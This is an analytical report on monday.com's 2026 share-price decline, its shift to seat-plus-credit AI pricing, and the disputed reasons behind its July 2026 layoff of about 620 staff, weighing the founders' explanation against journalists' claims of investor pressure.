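# Monday.com's 2026 share-price fall and the cause of its July layoffs

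## What does monday.com sell, and what did it announce in July 2026?

Monday.com is an Israeli software company based in Tel Aviv and listed on the Nasdaq since 2021. It sells subscriptions to software that teams use to plan and track their work. Two of its founders, Roy Mann and Eran Zinman, are joint chief executives. On 22 July 2026 they announced that about 620 people, a fifth of the staff, would lose their jobs. By then the shares had lost half their value since January. Zinman denied that the purpose was to save money or to replace people with AI, but not everyone believed him. Judging his denial requires knowing how the company makes money, which it had begun to change eleven weeks before the announcement.

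### The software and its customers

Monday.com sells software as a service (SaaS), which customers pay for by subscription and use over the internet. The software requires no programming and is built around boards, which are tables that a team shares. Each row is something the team tracks, such as a task, a client or a building site, and the columns show who is in charge of it, its progress and its due date. Users can view a board as a calendar or a timeline, or combine figures from many boards on one summary page. They can also set automatic rules, such as one that alerts a manager whenever a colleague marks a job as late.

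The company has built separate products on this base for particular departments. Monday work management, which handles projects of every kind, still brings in most of the revenue. Monday CRM (customer relationship management) stores a sales team's contacts and deals, monday service handles help-desk requests, and monday dev is for software developers. The company added an e-mail marketing tool to the CRM in 2025.

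Most of monday.com's customers are small. The company had more than 250,000 paying customers at the end of 2025, according to its annual report to American regulators, the *Form 20-F* (2026). Most work outside the technology industry, in fields such as real estate, banking and construction, and none accounts for more than 1% of revenue. Small teams can sign up online without help, while a sales force handles the larger accounts, on which the company has been spending more. Revenue was $1,232 million in 2025, up 27% from 2024. At the end of 2025 the company employed 3,155 people, 875 of them in engineering, product management and design.

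### From seats to seats plus credits

Until May 2026, monday.com charged mainly by the seat, meaning a customer paid a fixed price for each person who used the software. Its account managers watch how customers use the product and encourage them to add users. Income therefore rises and falls with how many of its customers' employees use the software, which is one reason investors came to see AI as a threat.

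In 2025 the company added several AI tools. Sidekick is an assistant that answers questions about a board and can edit it. Agents carry out tasks on their own after a user describes the job, and vibe builds small applications from a written request. In May 2026 monday.com put these tools at the centre of its product, which it now calls the AI Work Platform, and changed its prices to match. Mann and Zinman, in *monday.com Announces First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), presented the change as a way to grow the business as AI takes on more of its customers' work.

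Under the new pricing, customers pay for seats, which cover people, and buy credits in advance, which cover the work that AI does. The company's help page, *The pricing model for monday AI portfolio*, lists minimum monthly purchases of 1,000 credits on the Basic plan, 2,000 on Standard and 3,000 on Pro. Noori's guide on the company's website, *What are monday AI credits and how do they work?*, gives the price as one US cent per credit and lists how many credits each kind of task uses. Having AI sort an entry under a label takes 8 credits, an hour of meeting notes takes 120, and a task for an agent takes from about 10 to more than 250, depending on its complexity. All of a customer's staff share one pool of credits. When it runs out, the AI functions that need credits soon stop unless the customer moves up to a larger bundle, which it can do without changing its number of seats.

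A hypothetical design studio has ten employees on the Standard plan, which costs $12 a seat per month with annual billing. In one month, it uses AI to take notes at twelve hours of meetings (1,440 credits), label 200 client messages (1,600) and carry out 40 agent tasks at about 100 credits each (4,000). The total is about 7,040 credits, so the studio needs the 8,000-credit bundle.

| Monthly bill of the invented studio | Seats only | Seats plus credits |
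|---|---|---|
| Ten seats at $12 | $120 | $120 |
| 8,000 credits at $0.01 | none | $80 |
| Total | $120 | $200 |
| Total if the studio shrinks to five seats | $60 | $140 |

If a studio halves its staff, its bill falls by half under seat pricing, but by 30% if it also pays for credits. The studio may need more credits than before if it gives the departed employees' tasks to agents.

Credits had hardly begun to matter by July, however. The new rules apply only to customers who joined on or after 6 May 2026, and they don't cover the CRM, service and developer products. Some new customers also received an introductory discount that could make the smallest bundle free. Noori explains that customers can also avoid using credits by connecting an outside assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to their boards; monday.com deducts no credits for the connection but limits the number of data requests. Subscription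 Insider's *monday.com Links AI Pricing to Seats and Credits in Q1 Results* noted that the company had not disclosed how much revenue came from credits. Seats almost certainly still brought in nearly all of the company's revenue when the layoffs came.

### How the company measures its business

People arguing about the layoffs often use five terms from monday.com's accounts. The results for January to March 2026 include an example of each. Revenue in that quarter was $351.3 million, 24% more than a year earlier.

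Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. The invented studio, with ten seats and no credits, would have an ARR of $1,440. The calculation assumes that every contract expiring in the next twelve months will renew on the same terms, so a customer who has decided to leave still counts in full until the contract ends. Monday.com uses ARR largely to sort its customers by size. At the end of March, the 4,547 customers with an ARR above $50,000 made up 42% of the total. The 65,016 customers with more than ten users made up 82%, and roughly 185,000 small accounts made up the other 18%.

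Net dollar retention is what last year's customers pay now as a percentage of what they paid then. monday.com calculates it from ARR, counts customers who have left as zero, and averages the result over four quarters. The figure for the first quarter was 110%, so existing customers were paying about 10% more than a year before. Among those with an ARR above $50,000, it was 116%. Very roughly, existing customers accounted for ten points of the 24% growth in revenue and new ones for the rest. Price rises and extra seats both raise the measure, and monday.com acknowledged in its *Form 20-F* that price rises had helped bring it to 112% at the end of 2024.

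Adjusted operating margin is operating profit as a percentage of revenue, before share-based pay and certain one-off costs. Under standard accounting rules, operating profit for the quarter was $19.8 million, or 6% of revenue. Adding back $29.3 million of share-based pay gives $49.0 million, or 14%. Share-based pay is still a real cost to shareholders, because their stake in the company shrinks when employees receive new shares.

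Free cash flow is cash from operations minus spending on equipment and capitalised software (development work booked as an asset). Monday.com took in $104.7 million from operations and spent $2.9 million on those two items. It then added back about $1 million spent on building its headquarters, giving adjusted free cash flow of $102.8 million. This is twice the adjusted operating profit, largely because customers pay in advance. The balance of prepaid subscriptions that the company had yet to deliver grew by $45.6 million in the quarter.

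With its first-quarter results, monday.com published guidance, a forecast of its own revenue and profit, for 2026. It forecast revenue of $1,466–1,474 million, an adjusted operating margin of about 13% and adjusted free cash flow of $280–290 million. The revenue forecast implies growth of 19% to 20%, down from 27% in 2025. For the second quarter, the company expected revenue growth of 18% to 19%.

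### The July filing

Monday.com told investors about the layoffs in a Form 6-K, which foreign companies with US-listed shares use to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *‘Painful Decision’* (Kovar, 2026), published in the trade publication CRN, quoted the filing's main passages. The company planned to cut about 20% of its workforce to support "a leaner, more focused operating model". It also expected to keep hiring throughout 2026 in areas it considered strategic, so its workforce may shrink by less than 20% over the year.

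In a letter to employees that he posted on LinkedIn, Zinman said the reorganised company would have fewer layers of management and that teams would make more of their own decisions. Staff would work more closely with customers and spend more time at customers' sites. Some existing jobs would change and new ones would be created. According to The Jerusalem Post's *monday.com to cut 20% of global workforce*, the new sales approach was meant to introduce existing customers to AI at a pace that suited them, while serving new customers who want AI tools from the first day. The company offered departing employees financial help, early vesting of shares, continued medical cover and emotional support, according to the same article.

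In the filing, monday.com estimated the net charge at $45–55 million. Severance pay, benefits and related costs account for $30–35 million, or roughly $50,000 for each person leaving, and write-downs on office space account for another $30–35 million. The company then subtracted a credit of about $15 million for share-based pay from the $60–70 million total. Such a credit usually arises when employees leave before their share awards have vested and the employer reverses the expense it had recorded for them.

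Most of the cash cost is severance. A write-down lowers the book value of a company's offices but not the rent it owes. Monday.com's office leases were on its books at $160.1 million at the end of March, and the write-down equals about a fifth of that, roughly the same proportion as the cut in staff.

### How many jobs, and where

Reports that day gave two figures for the number of jobs to be cut. The Israeli business daily Globes first published *monday.com to lay off 630, as it adapts to AI* (2026). It then changed the opening paragraph and retitled the article *monday.com to lay off 620, as it adapts to AI*, but the letter to employees quoted further down still gave 630. Zinman's LinkedIn post gave about 620, as Kovar reported, and so did The Jerusalem Post and Constantin (2026), in *Monday.com is cutting 20 percent of its workforce*. The larger figure may be 20% of the 3,155 people the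 company employed at the end of 2025, which comes to 631. The smaller figure has better authority because Zinman, a chief executive, published it under his own name.

Either number is close to the 650 or so people monday.com added in 2025, when its headcount grew by 26%. The cut therefore took the company back to roughly its size at the end of 2024.

About 350 of the jobs were in Israel, or 20% of the 1,729 employees monday.com had there at the end of 2025. The cut was also 20% for the company as a whole. Outside Israel, about 270 of some 1,430 employees lost their jobs, or 19%, so the layoffs fell almost evenly on the company's home country and its offices abroad. Globes reported that the 350 were half of the employees at the development centre on Yitzhak Sadeh Street in Tel Aviv, and kept the claim when it corrected the total. That cannot be right, because the street is the address of the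 head office, which would then have had only 700 of the company's employees in Israel. The error may have come from Israel's share of the jobs cut, which was 56%, close to its 55% share of the workforce.

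## How far did the shares fall in 2026, and why?

Monday.com's shares ended 2025 at $147.56. On 21 July 2026, the day before the company announced the layoffs, they closed at $72.84. Almost all of the fall came in the first six weeks of the year. Over the next five months the price moved between about $59 and $95 and ended close to its early-February level.

### From the 2021 peak to July 2026

The company went public in June 2021 at a valuation of $6.8 billion, according to Ynet's *Monday.com cuts 20% of workforce in AI overhaul*. Its market value peaked later that year at more than $19 billion, according to Globes' *Layoffs and AI agents lift monday.com 80% since April* (2026). The shares then slumped and recovered. A price table in UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* lists them at $135.79 in March 2023 and $326.58 in February 2025.

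The decline that preceded the layoffs began in the summer of 2025. Eulerpool's list of daily closing prices, *monday.com (MNDY) Stock Price*, starts at $291.18 on 23 July 2025. The price fell 30% between 7 and 11 August, from $247.40 to $174.13, when the company reported its second-quarter results. It fell another 12% on 10 November, to $166.21. That day, monday.com reported a record adjusted profit but forecast that revenue growth would slow from 26% to 22% in the following quarter, according to CTech's *Monday.com shares plunge despite record profit and strong quarter*.

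Monday.com's shares fell 22% in January 2026, with no quarterly results to explain the drop. They were at $98.00 by Friday 6 February, then fell 21% to $77.63 on Monday 9 February.

The results published that day beat analysts' forecasts for both revenue and profit, and revenue for the last quarter of 2025 had grown by 25%, Lahiri (2026) reported in *Monday.com Slides To 52-Week Low After Cautious Outlook*. But the company's guidance disappointed investors. Monday.com forecast 2026 revenue of $1,452–1,462 million, below the $1,477 million analysts had expected, and an adjusted operating margin of 11–12%, down from 14% in 2025. It also withdrew its target of $1.8 billion in revenue for 2027, which it had repeated only three months earlier, according to Glancy Law, a law firm seeking shareholders who had lost money. To reach that target from the middle of the new forecast, revenue would have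 had to grow by 24% in 2027, after growing by about 18% in 2026.

The revenue forecast was less than 1.5% below what analysts expected. A gap that small can take a fifth off a company's value because investors are paying for many years of growth. After five years of growing by 15% a year, revenue is about a fifth lower than it would have been at 20%. Revenue for the first three quarters of 2026, plus the company's November forecast for the fourth, comes to about $1,474 million, almost exactly what analysts had expected in February. The loss of the 2027 target probably contributed more to the share-price fall than the 2026 forecast did.

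The lowest close, $58.81, came in April. The price climbed to $95.47 on 1 June but fell back to $67.09 by 25 June. On 23 July, the day after the layoffs, Globes' *AI layoffs mount amid software sector bloodbath* put the market value at $3.1 billion, less than half the company's value when it listed.

### Why reports give 50%, 75% and over 80%

News reports on the layoffs gave at least three figures for the share-price fall. All of them are right, but they differ because each is measured from a different starting point.

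| Starting point | Then | 22–23 July 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $147.56 a share | $73.91 a share | 50% |
| A year earlier (23 July 2025) | $291.18 a share | $73.91 a share | 75% |
| Peak in 2021 | over $19 billion | $3.1 billion | about 84% |

Globes first reported the layoffs with the shares down 50% since the beginning of the year and more than 80% from their peak. Constantin wrote that they had lost over half their value in 2026 and about 75% from their highest price of the past 52 weeks. The shares had halved in the second half of 2025 and then halved again in 2026, which left them at a quarter of their price before the first fall. The figure for 2026 alone excludes the first halving, which happened before most people had heard of a software selloff.

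The last row compares market values, which depend on the number of shares as well as their price. Monday.com had been buying back its own stock, and by November 2026 it had 16.6% fewer shares than a year before, according to Equibles' *MNDY · monday.com Ltd*. This reduction makes the company's market value fall further than its share price.

### The software selloff

Monday.com fell along with most of its industry. Early in 2026, investors sold shares in SaaS companies for fear that AI would damage the subscription business, a sell-off nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse". Fintool's *Monday.com Crashes 21% as 'Software-Mageddon' Enters Second Week* (2026), an article by an AI agent, put the loss across the sector at roughly $1 trillion in under two weeks, a figure best read as an order of magnitude. The timing fits monday.com's share price, which fell 8% on 29 January and 10% on 3 February, when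 the company published no results.

Investors had two fears. One was that customers would need fewer employees because of AI and so would pay for fewer seats. Ynet's *Monday.com made its AI bet, now investors want their ‘pound of flesh’* called this a direct strategic threat to the way companies like Monday.com charge.

The other fear was that customers would stop needing the product. With "vibe coding", a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes it, so a company might build its own project tracker instead of subscribing to one. In February, reporters at the television network CNBC made their own copy of monday.com, according to the trade site UC Today. Monday.com's boards were easy to imitate because they are essentially shared tables with rules attached. A copy of the boards still lacks the security controls, links to other programs and support staff that large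 customers pay for, though a five-person firm may not need them.

By the summer, the accounts showed little sign of either fear coming true. Net dollar retention was 109% in the second quarter, according to Quartr's *monday.com (MNDY) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. It would have dropped below 100% if customers had been cutting seats or leaving in large numbers, although price rises may have hidden some cuts. The value of signed contracts that monday.com had yet to fulfil rose 34%, to $937 million. Customers would have been unlikely to commit to that much if they expected to replace the software soon.

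### Slower growth and fewer new customers

The company also had problems of its own, which are easier to measure. Its growth had been slowing since 2025, and investors responded by selling shares when new results came out. The table lists four results days on which the shares fell.

| Results day | Change in share price | Revenue growth reported | Growth forecast for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
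| 10 November 2025 | −12% | 26% | 22% |
| 9 February 2026 | −21% | 25% | about 20% |
| 10 August 2026 | about −5% | 22% | 16–17% |
| 9 November 2026 | about −13% | 19% | about 14% |

Monday.com usually beat its forecasts by roughly three percentage points. Even if investors added a few points to each new forecast to account for this, the result was still lower every time.

The slowdown in revenue growth came more from new customers than from existing ones. In the last quarter of 2025, revenue grew 25% and net dollar retention was 110%, so existing customers contributed about ten points of the growth and new customers about fifteen. By the third quarter of 2026, growth was 19% and retention was 108%, so existing customers contributed about eight points and new customers about eleven. New customers account for about four of the six points lost. This split is approximate because retention is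 a four-quarter average, which lags recent changes.

Many new customers are small teams that find monday.com through an online search. To reach them, the company relies on performance marketing, which is online advertising paid for by result, such as a click or an enquiry. This advertising had started to work less well. In August 2025, StockStory (2025), a share-research service, already listed trouble with small businesses among the main themes of monday.com's results. According to VectorShift's summary of the August 2026 results, demand from smaller customers and from paid search was still volatile, and management assumed no rebound in its forecasts.

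Small accounts brought in only 18% of annual recurring revenue at the end of March, so losing some of them does limited harm at first. But some would have grown into large accounts, so an investor who saw fewer teams signing up could reasonably expect slower growth for years.

Retention fell more gradually, from 112% at the end of 2024 to 108% in the third quarter of 2026. StockStory's *Why monday.com (MNDY) stock is down today* (2026) reported a much steeper drop, from 113% to 108% in one quarter, but Quartr gives 109% for the earlier quarter. The 113% is probably the rate for customers with more than ten users, which the company reports separately and is always higher.

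### How much of the fall was common to the sector?

The timing of the fall helps separate the sector's troubles from monday.com's own. The shares lost $73.65 between the end of 2025 and 22 July. About two-thirds of that loss, $49.56, came before the company reported results on 9 February, while investors were selling software shares in general. The shares fell $20.37 on the day of the results and only another $3.72 over the next five months.

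Over the year to July 2026, the company's own news looks more important than investors' fears about AI. Around half of the 75% fall came when the company reported results in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a software company's cautious forecast did more damage when investors already suspected that AI would shrink its market.

A comparison with other companies gives a second estimate, though individual companies are a rougher gauge than a software index would be.

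| | Change since the start of 2026 | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| monday.com | −50% | late July |
| Amdocs (software for telecoms companies) | −35.5% | late July |
| monday.com | −36.4% | early November |
| Salesforce (sales software) | −16.0% | early November |
| SAP (business software) | +0.3% | early November |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | +7.5% | early November |

The July figure for Amdocs comes from Ynet and the November figures from Equibles. Wix, which sells website-building software, had fallen about as far as monday.com by July. The broader stock market rose, so the losses were specific to software. Amdocs lost about 70% as much as monday.com, and Salesforce 44% as much. Together with the dates, this suggests that roughly half to two-thirds of monday.com's fall in 2026 was common to the sector. That estimate is uncertain because SAP lost nothing. SAP is far larger than monday.com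 and sells accounting and supply systems that large companies cannot easily replace.

Monday.com's shares moved day to day with those of its closest peers. Eulerpool calculates correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the period, between its share price and HubSpot's, where 1 would mean the two moved in perfect step. HubSpot also sells sales software. Two falling shares will show a high correlation even if they are falling for different reasons, but investors do seem to have treated the two companies as the same kind of risk.

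### What a value of $3.1 billion implied

Investors often compare software companies by dividing a company's value by its revenue. They first subtract its cash, since a buyer of the whole company would get the cash as well. At the end of June monday.com had about $1.07 billion in cash and securities, and the middle of its revenue guidance for 2026 was about $1.47 billion. In late July the calculation was:

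- Market value minus cash: $3.1 billion − $1.07 billion = $2.03 billion
- Divided by forecast revenue: $2.03 billion ÷ $1.47 billion = about 1.4

Investors were therefore paying about $1.40 for each dollar of yearly revenue from a business that had just grown by 22%. This was about seven times the adjusted free cash flow the company expected for the year, although that measure ignores the cost of paying staff in shares. That price makes sense only if investors expect growth to fade quickly or the business to shrink.

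Investors had valued the company much more highly relative to its sales a year earlier. In August 2025, just after the 30% drop, StockStory gave the market value as $8.95 billion, and the company expected revenue of $1.23 billion for that year. Market value was therefore 7.3 times expected revenue, without subtracting cash. The same calculation for July 2026 gives 2.1. Forecast revenue had risen by a fifth between the two dates, so the entire fall in value came from investors paying less for each dollar of sales.

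Analysts lowered their price targets as the shares fell. UBS, which rated the shares neutral throughout, cut its target from $350 in February 2025 to $140 on 1 February 2026 and to $93 eight days later, when the shares had already fallen to $77.63.

### The price after the layoffs

On 22 July the shares rose 1.5%, to $73.91. They had been up 1.9% before the market opened, according to Benzinga's *monday.com Slashes 20% of Jobs to Double Down on AI* (2026).

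Other reports described a fall. Ynet wrote that the shares dropped more than 4% after the announcement, which does not match that day's closing price. The figure may come from another day, since the shares had fallen 5.1% on 21 July, before the news. Webull's headline, *monday.com (MNDY) Is Down 8.4% After Major AI‑Driven Restructuring And Layoffs*, also seems to refer to an earlier fall. The shares fell by exactly 8.4% from 15 to 22 July, all of it before the company announced anything.

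The shares rose over the next two and a half weeks. On 10 August, after the second-quarter results, they fell by as much as 12% before recovering to about 5% down, which left the market value at roughly $3.6 billion, CTech reported. The company had therefore been worth about $3.8 billion before the results, over a fifth more than on the day after the layoffs. CTech attributed the drop to monday.com leaving its 2026 revenue guidance unchanged, although it had just beaten expectations. Given first-half revenue and the third-quarter forecast, that guidance implied fourth-quarter revenue of about $385 million, or growth of only around 15%.

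By late October the share price was above $100, a level it had touched only briefly in August. It rose 17.9% in the week to 23 October, taking the market value to $4.5 billion. Globes, in a headline, credited the layoffs and the company's AI agents for an 80% gain since April. But by the eve of the layoffs, the shares were already 24% above their April low. Software shares in general were also recovering. StockStory, citing CNBC, attributed one of monday.com's biggest daily gains that month to investors moving money from chipmakers into software, as fears eased that AI would make software obsolete. Monday.com had also launched a voice agent for sales calls that week, and it is unclear how much this contributed to the rise.

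The shares had lost much of the gain before the next results. They were at $87.93 on the last trading day before 9 November, according to Investing.com's *Monday.Com Ltd (MNDY)*. Third-quarter revenue grew 19% and beat forecasts, but the company warned that its shift to AI was causing operational difficulties. It also forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $380–382 million, below the $385.7 million analysts had expected. EconoTimes' *monday.com Targets $380 Million to $382 Million in Fiscal 2026’s Final Quarter* (2026) put the forecast growth at about 14%. The shares closed at about $76.40, a fall of 13%. That price is calculated from *monday.com (NASDAQ:MNDY) Price Target Cut to $90.00 by Analysts at UBS Group* (Wallace, 2026), which put the bank's new $90 target 17.83% above the previous close.

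On 4 December the share price was $70.13 and the company's market value was $2.96 billion, according to Investing.com's British page. The price was about 4% lower than on the day before the layoffs.

### Why the price cannot reveal the motive

A rise or fall in the shares cannot show whether monday.com cut jobs to please investors, because the price reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Investors who thought the aim was to save money would have had reason to buy, since lower costs raise profits. So would investors who accepted Zinman's explanation that the aim was to build a faster organisation, since that may raise profits through higher sales.

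Along with the job cuts, monday.com confirmed its revenue growth forecast and raised its forecast for the adjusted operating margin. The shares' rise on 22 July was a response to all of this news, and the effect of each part cannot be worked out from the closing price alone.

A 1.5% move was small for these shares and could easily have happened on a day without any news. Equibles puts their volatility over the past year at 66%, which corresponds to a typical daily change of about 4%. StockStory counted 49 moves of more than 5% in twelve months.

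The fall before July is more relevant, because the founders knew about it when they decided on the layoffs. Eulerpool lists Mann as the owner of 9.6% of the shares and Zinman of 3.4%, so both had lost a lot of money and had a personal interest in a recovery. That gave them a reason to do something investors would like, but they would have had the same reason even if they had cut the jobs for another purpose. The timing is also weak evidence. If the low share price alone had forced the layoffs, they would have been more likely to come in April, but a company may need months to plan how to dismiss a fifth of its staff.

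## What reasons did monday.com give, and what did its critics answer?

Mann and Zinman gave one reason for the layoffs. They wrote that they had built the company to sell software that tracks work, and that it was the wrong organisation for selling AI that does the work. Most outsiders were asking whether AI or financial pressure had caused the cut, but Zinman denied that the aim was to save money or to replace people with AI. Journalists at Globes and Ynet doubted him, partly because he had spoken against mass layoffs only weeks earlier.

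### The founders' explanation

CTech's *Monday.com cuts 20% of workforce as it restructures for the AI era* quotes the founders' letter and the company's Q&A for staff. The founders wrote that over the previous nine months, monday.com had moved from helping customers manage their work to doing the work for them. They had then concluded that new products and a new strategy were not enough and that the organisation had to change as well. Nine months before the letter was October 2025, after the August plunge in the shares but before the software selloff of early 2026, so the strategy was not a reaction to that selloff, though the layoffs may have been.

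The company's answers to staff were more concrete. It said work that should have taken a few days had often taken months because of repeated meetings and "endless friction", which it did not blame on its employees. The founders expected the flatter structure to remove that friction.

Zinman wrote in the LinkedIn post that Kovar quoted that the decision was "not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI" and that "improving margins was not the purpose". He promised to put the "vast majority" of the savings back into staff, products, AI and growth. According to Ynet, the founders also wrote that they did not expect fewer people to do the same amount of work.

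A company can manage with a fifth fewer people if the rest work harder, if machines take over some tasks, or if some of the work was unnecessary. The founders ruled out the first two explanations, so their account depends on monday.com having wasted a lot of time on coordination. That is plausible for a company whose headcount grew by 26% in 2025. Ten people can form 45 pairs and eight can form 28, so a group that shrinks by a fifth loses more than a third of its possible pairs. The real gain would be smaller, because in a company with teams and managers most of those pairs never need to talk.

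Even so, the explanation shows why jobs might change better than it shows why they were cut. Monday.com could have removed layers of management by moving managers into the teams, and sending staff to customers' offices normally takes more people. The plan to keep hiring suggests that the founders wanted different skills, which would explain some of the dismissals but not why they wanted a smaller company.

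The denials also cover less than they appear to. A company can welcome higher margins from a decision without having made it for that purpose. In the statement Globes reported, the company denied making a short-term move to cut costs, which does not rule out a long-term one. Management also told staff that AI was already valuable inside the company, and CTech reported that AI tools had allowed it to grow without adding employees at the same pace. A company in that position needs fewer people than it otherwise would, even if AI has not replaced any individual employee.

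Zinman had a commercial reason to avoid saying that AI had replaced employees, because monday.com still earned nearly all its revenue from seats. If he had announced that AI could do the work of a fifth of his staff, he would have confirmed what investors feared about his customers. His denial may be true, but he would probably have made it even if it were false.

Other software companies used similar words. Cloudflare's *Building for the future*, which announced the internet-services company's own layoffs, described them as "not a cost-cutting exercise" and as preparation for an era of AI agents. Atlassian (2026), a monday.com competitor, also denied that AI was replacing people, but it admitted that AI changes the number of roles a company needs, which Zinman did not do in July.

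The founders' later explanation, published in August in *monday.com Announces Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), was that the quarter had strengthened their belief that the strategy was working and that "it was time to move faster". ARR from AI products had doubled since the first quarter and made up 17% of net new ARR, the quarter's increase in total ARR. AI products had therefore become a source of growth by the end of June, three weeks before the layoffs, although the older business still supplied the other 83%.

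### What Zinman had said in May and June

In *Monday.com's AI Hiring Lesson; BuzzFeed's Rescue*, a column on the technology news site The Information, Peers reported that monday.com expected in May to keep its headcount flat because AI was making its employees more productive. Peers suggested that mass layoffs might be the wrong place to look for AI's effect on employment, which at monday.com appeared in hiring.

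Zinman was more optimistic in June. On the day of the layoffs, Meital Weisberg of Globes recalled his June statements in a Hebrew article whose title translates as *Monday insisted there was no need for extensive layoffs. Suddenly everything changed* (Weisberg, 2026). According to Weisberg, Zinman had said that AI would only enlarge the workforce, promised that monday.com was not replacing people, and rejected the example of Wix, which had cut a fifth of its staff in May. Less than two months after those statements, he cut the same proportion of monday.com's staff and still denied that efficiency was the aim.

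The May and June statements are compatible if Zinman expected a flat year followed by growth, but neither fits the dismissal of 620 people in July. He may already have known about the plan in June, since dismissing that many people in several countries and writing down offices takes time to prepare. As chief executive of a listed company, he could not have revealed such a plan in an interview, but he could have declined to discuss layoffs instead of arguing against them.

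He may instead have changed his mind. The new strategy would then be a poor explanation by itself, because it was already about eight months old in June and he had evidently thought it compatible with a growing workforce. The share price, by contrast, had just fallen 30% between 1 and 25 June. That fits the critics' account, though no layoffs followed the April low.

Some evidence also supports the founders. The company's podcast ran a series about its internal changes, apparently recorded before July. The description of one episode, *Eran Zinman on monday.com's Biggest Shift*, refers to changes still in progress and to old ways of working that needed a fundamental overhaul, so Zinman seems not to have invented the reorganisation to justify the layoffs. The description of another episode with both founders, *The Real Impact of AI on the SaaS World*, lists "replacing human tasks" as one of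 three parts of bringing AI into a company. Replacing a task need not eliminate a job, but an employer who replaces enough tasks will need fewer people.

### The Globes headline and the article beneath it

Globes published the best-known version of the opposing account on 23 July. The headline of its Hebrew article, *Monday and Fiverr discovered* (Habib-Valdhorn, 2026), says in translation that monday.com, Wix and Fiverr had found that "when the share falls by more than 50%, the options are limited". It does not claim that the companies had no choice. The summary below the headline places the three companies in a worldwide wave of "AI layoffs" at businesses whose shares had plunged as AI developed. It cites the news site TechCrunch's count of 165,000 people dismissed in the first half of 2026.

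The English edition has a different headline, about layoffs amid a "bloodbath" in software, and mentions only that the companies made deep cuts after their shares plunged. In the article, Globes gives four possible reasons for AI layoffs and allows that several may apply at once:

- AI replaces human work, or does it faster or more cheaply.
- The company cuts staff to free money for investment in AI.
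- AI threatens the company's business model, so it must cut back and change to survive.
- AI is a convenient excuse for cuts the company would probably have made anyway.

Habib-Valdhorn does not say which of these applies to monday.com. The passage on the company covers its size, the fall in its shares, its own account of the new product and the change in pricing, and ends by saying that the stock market was not yet convinced. In it, Habib-Valdhorn quotes no shareholder who asked for layoffs and does not explain how the low share price might have led to them.

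The text therefore supports the headline's order of events, in which the share price fell before the layoffs, better than it supports a causal link. It comes closest to a causal link in the third reason, that companies have "no choice" but to cut back. But under that reason, companies must cut back because their business model is threatened, and the falling share price is a symptom of the threat. A company could face that threat with a high share price, or have a low share price for other reasons.

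A low share price can still limit a company that has plenty of cash, because the company has to issue more shares to raise money, buy another business or pay employees in stock. An award worth $100,000 took about 343 monday.com shares at the July 2025 price, but about 1,353 at the price on the day of the layoffs. Existing shareholders would have given up about four times as much of the company for the same award.

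In the week before the layoffs, Monday.com disclosed that its board had cancelled 10.875 million unissued shares set aside for employees, CTech reported. The company said it wanted to avoid needless dilution. The cancelled shares were equal to about a quarter of all the shares in existence at the time. Because the company had never issued them, the cancellation took nothing from employees and saved no cash. But it shows the board addressing a shareholder concern days before the job cuts, and the company would need fewer shares for future awards if it employed fewer people.

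Avishai Abrahami, the founder and chief executive of Wix, had just faced the same decision. He is also a director of monday.com and was one of its first investors, according to Globes. So Zinman had publicly rejected the approach of one of his own directors before making a similar cut. Nothing published shows that Abrahami pressed him to make it.

### Did investors demand the layoffs?

Tal Shahaf of Ynet made a more explicit case against the company in a Hebrew article of 22 July, *The investors demand their pound of flesh* (Shahaf, 2026), calling the layoffs an efficiency measure meant to placate investors. Shahaf argued that investors feared AI would defeat monday.com and wanted layoffs in exchange for giving the company more time. Shahaf also described talk on Wall Street of high costs, disappointing marketing and a clear demand for better profits.

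Shahaf cites three of the company's actions as evidence for efficiency. The most relevant is that monday.com raised its forecast for the 2026 adjusted operating margin from 13% to 15% on the day it announced the cuts. A company that immediately reinvested all its savings would not expect such an increase, but Zinman had promised to reinvest only most of monday.com's savings.

Shahaf's second piece of evidence, the reduction in office space, is weaker. A company that cuts a fifth of its staff needs less office space whatever its reason for the cuts. CTech also reported that monday.com had dropped a 1,000-square-metre expansion in one Tel Aviv tower but was temporarily adding three floors in another.

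Monday.com's credits are a charge for AI work done on behalf of customers. They may help the company earn money from customers who employ fewer people, but they are not evidence of how many people monday.com itself needs. Shahaf is therefore wrong, in the Hebrew text, to treat the move towards charging for AI use as a way to replace existing employees with AI tools. The English edition makes the more careful point that the company's strategy suits a market in which AI lets businesses operate with fewer workers.

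Shahaf infers the demand from investor sentiment and the company's response, without naming a fund or shareholder that made it. The inference is reasonable, because executives can tell what investors want from the share price and analysts' questions, and may act on it without being told to. But the facts are also consistent with the founders acting for their own reasons and then citing the higher margin because they knew investors would like it.

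Five days later, Shahaf gave a fuller account of the cause in *Some of the companies no longer have a right to exist* (Shahaf, 2026), again in Hebrew. Shahaf wrote that, on paper, the company had no reason to make such a painful cut, because its revenue was growing and its results were respectable or better. The cause, in Shahaf's view, was the threat to seat pricing, which was driving investors out of SaaS companies even when their results were faultless.

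In this second article Shahaf also describes monday.com's layoffs more favourably. Shahaf argues that the market may reward cuts that look like an early move to more efficient technology, as monday.com's did, while cuts at Wix and Amdocs looked like a defence against lost revenue. This is close to Zinman's claim, reported by Constantin, that he was going on the offensive. However, Shahaf is describing how investors saw the layoffs, and a company under pressure has good reason to make its cuts look voluntary.

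### Analysts who defended the company

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told the trade magazine CIO that the restructuring was "not a distress signal" but "a deliberate reset", according to UC Today's *monday.com Cuts 20% of Its Workforce* (2026). He based this view on the product, arguing that an AI agent can act more reliably on monday.com's boards than on loose documents or old chat messages, because the boards store work in a fixed structure and record who may see or change each item. He added that rivals including Asana, Atlassian, Microsoft and ServiceNow were catching up fast.

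This is a good argument that monday.com had an opportunity worth reorganising for, but it does not establish why the company laid off 620 people to pursue it. A company that is not in distress can still feel pressure from its shareholders, so Gogia's remark is a better reply to the claim that monday.com was in trouble than to Shahaf. Melody Brue of Moor Insights & Strategy was more guarded, cautioning that a restructuring can look confident on paper and still be hard on the people involved.

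Tyler Manee offered a defence similar to Kovar's. Manee runs Ability Ops, a 13-person American firm that sets up monday.com's software for clients. He thought monday.com had grown up before AI and was now reorganising for it, becoming as flat as his own firm. He knows the product well, but monday.com named his firm its partner of the year in 2025, so he is hardly neutral.

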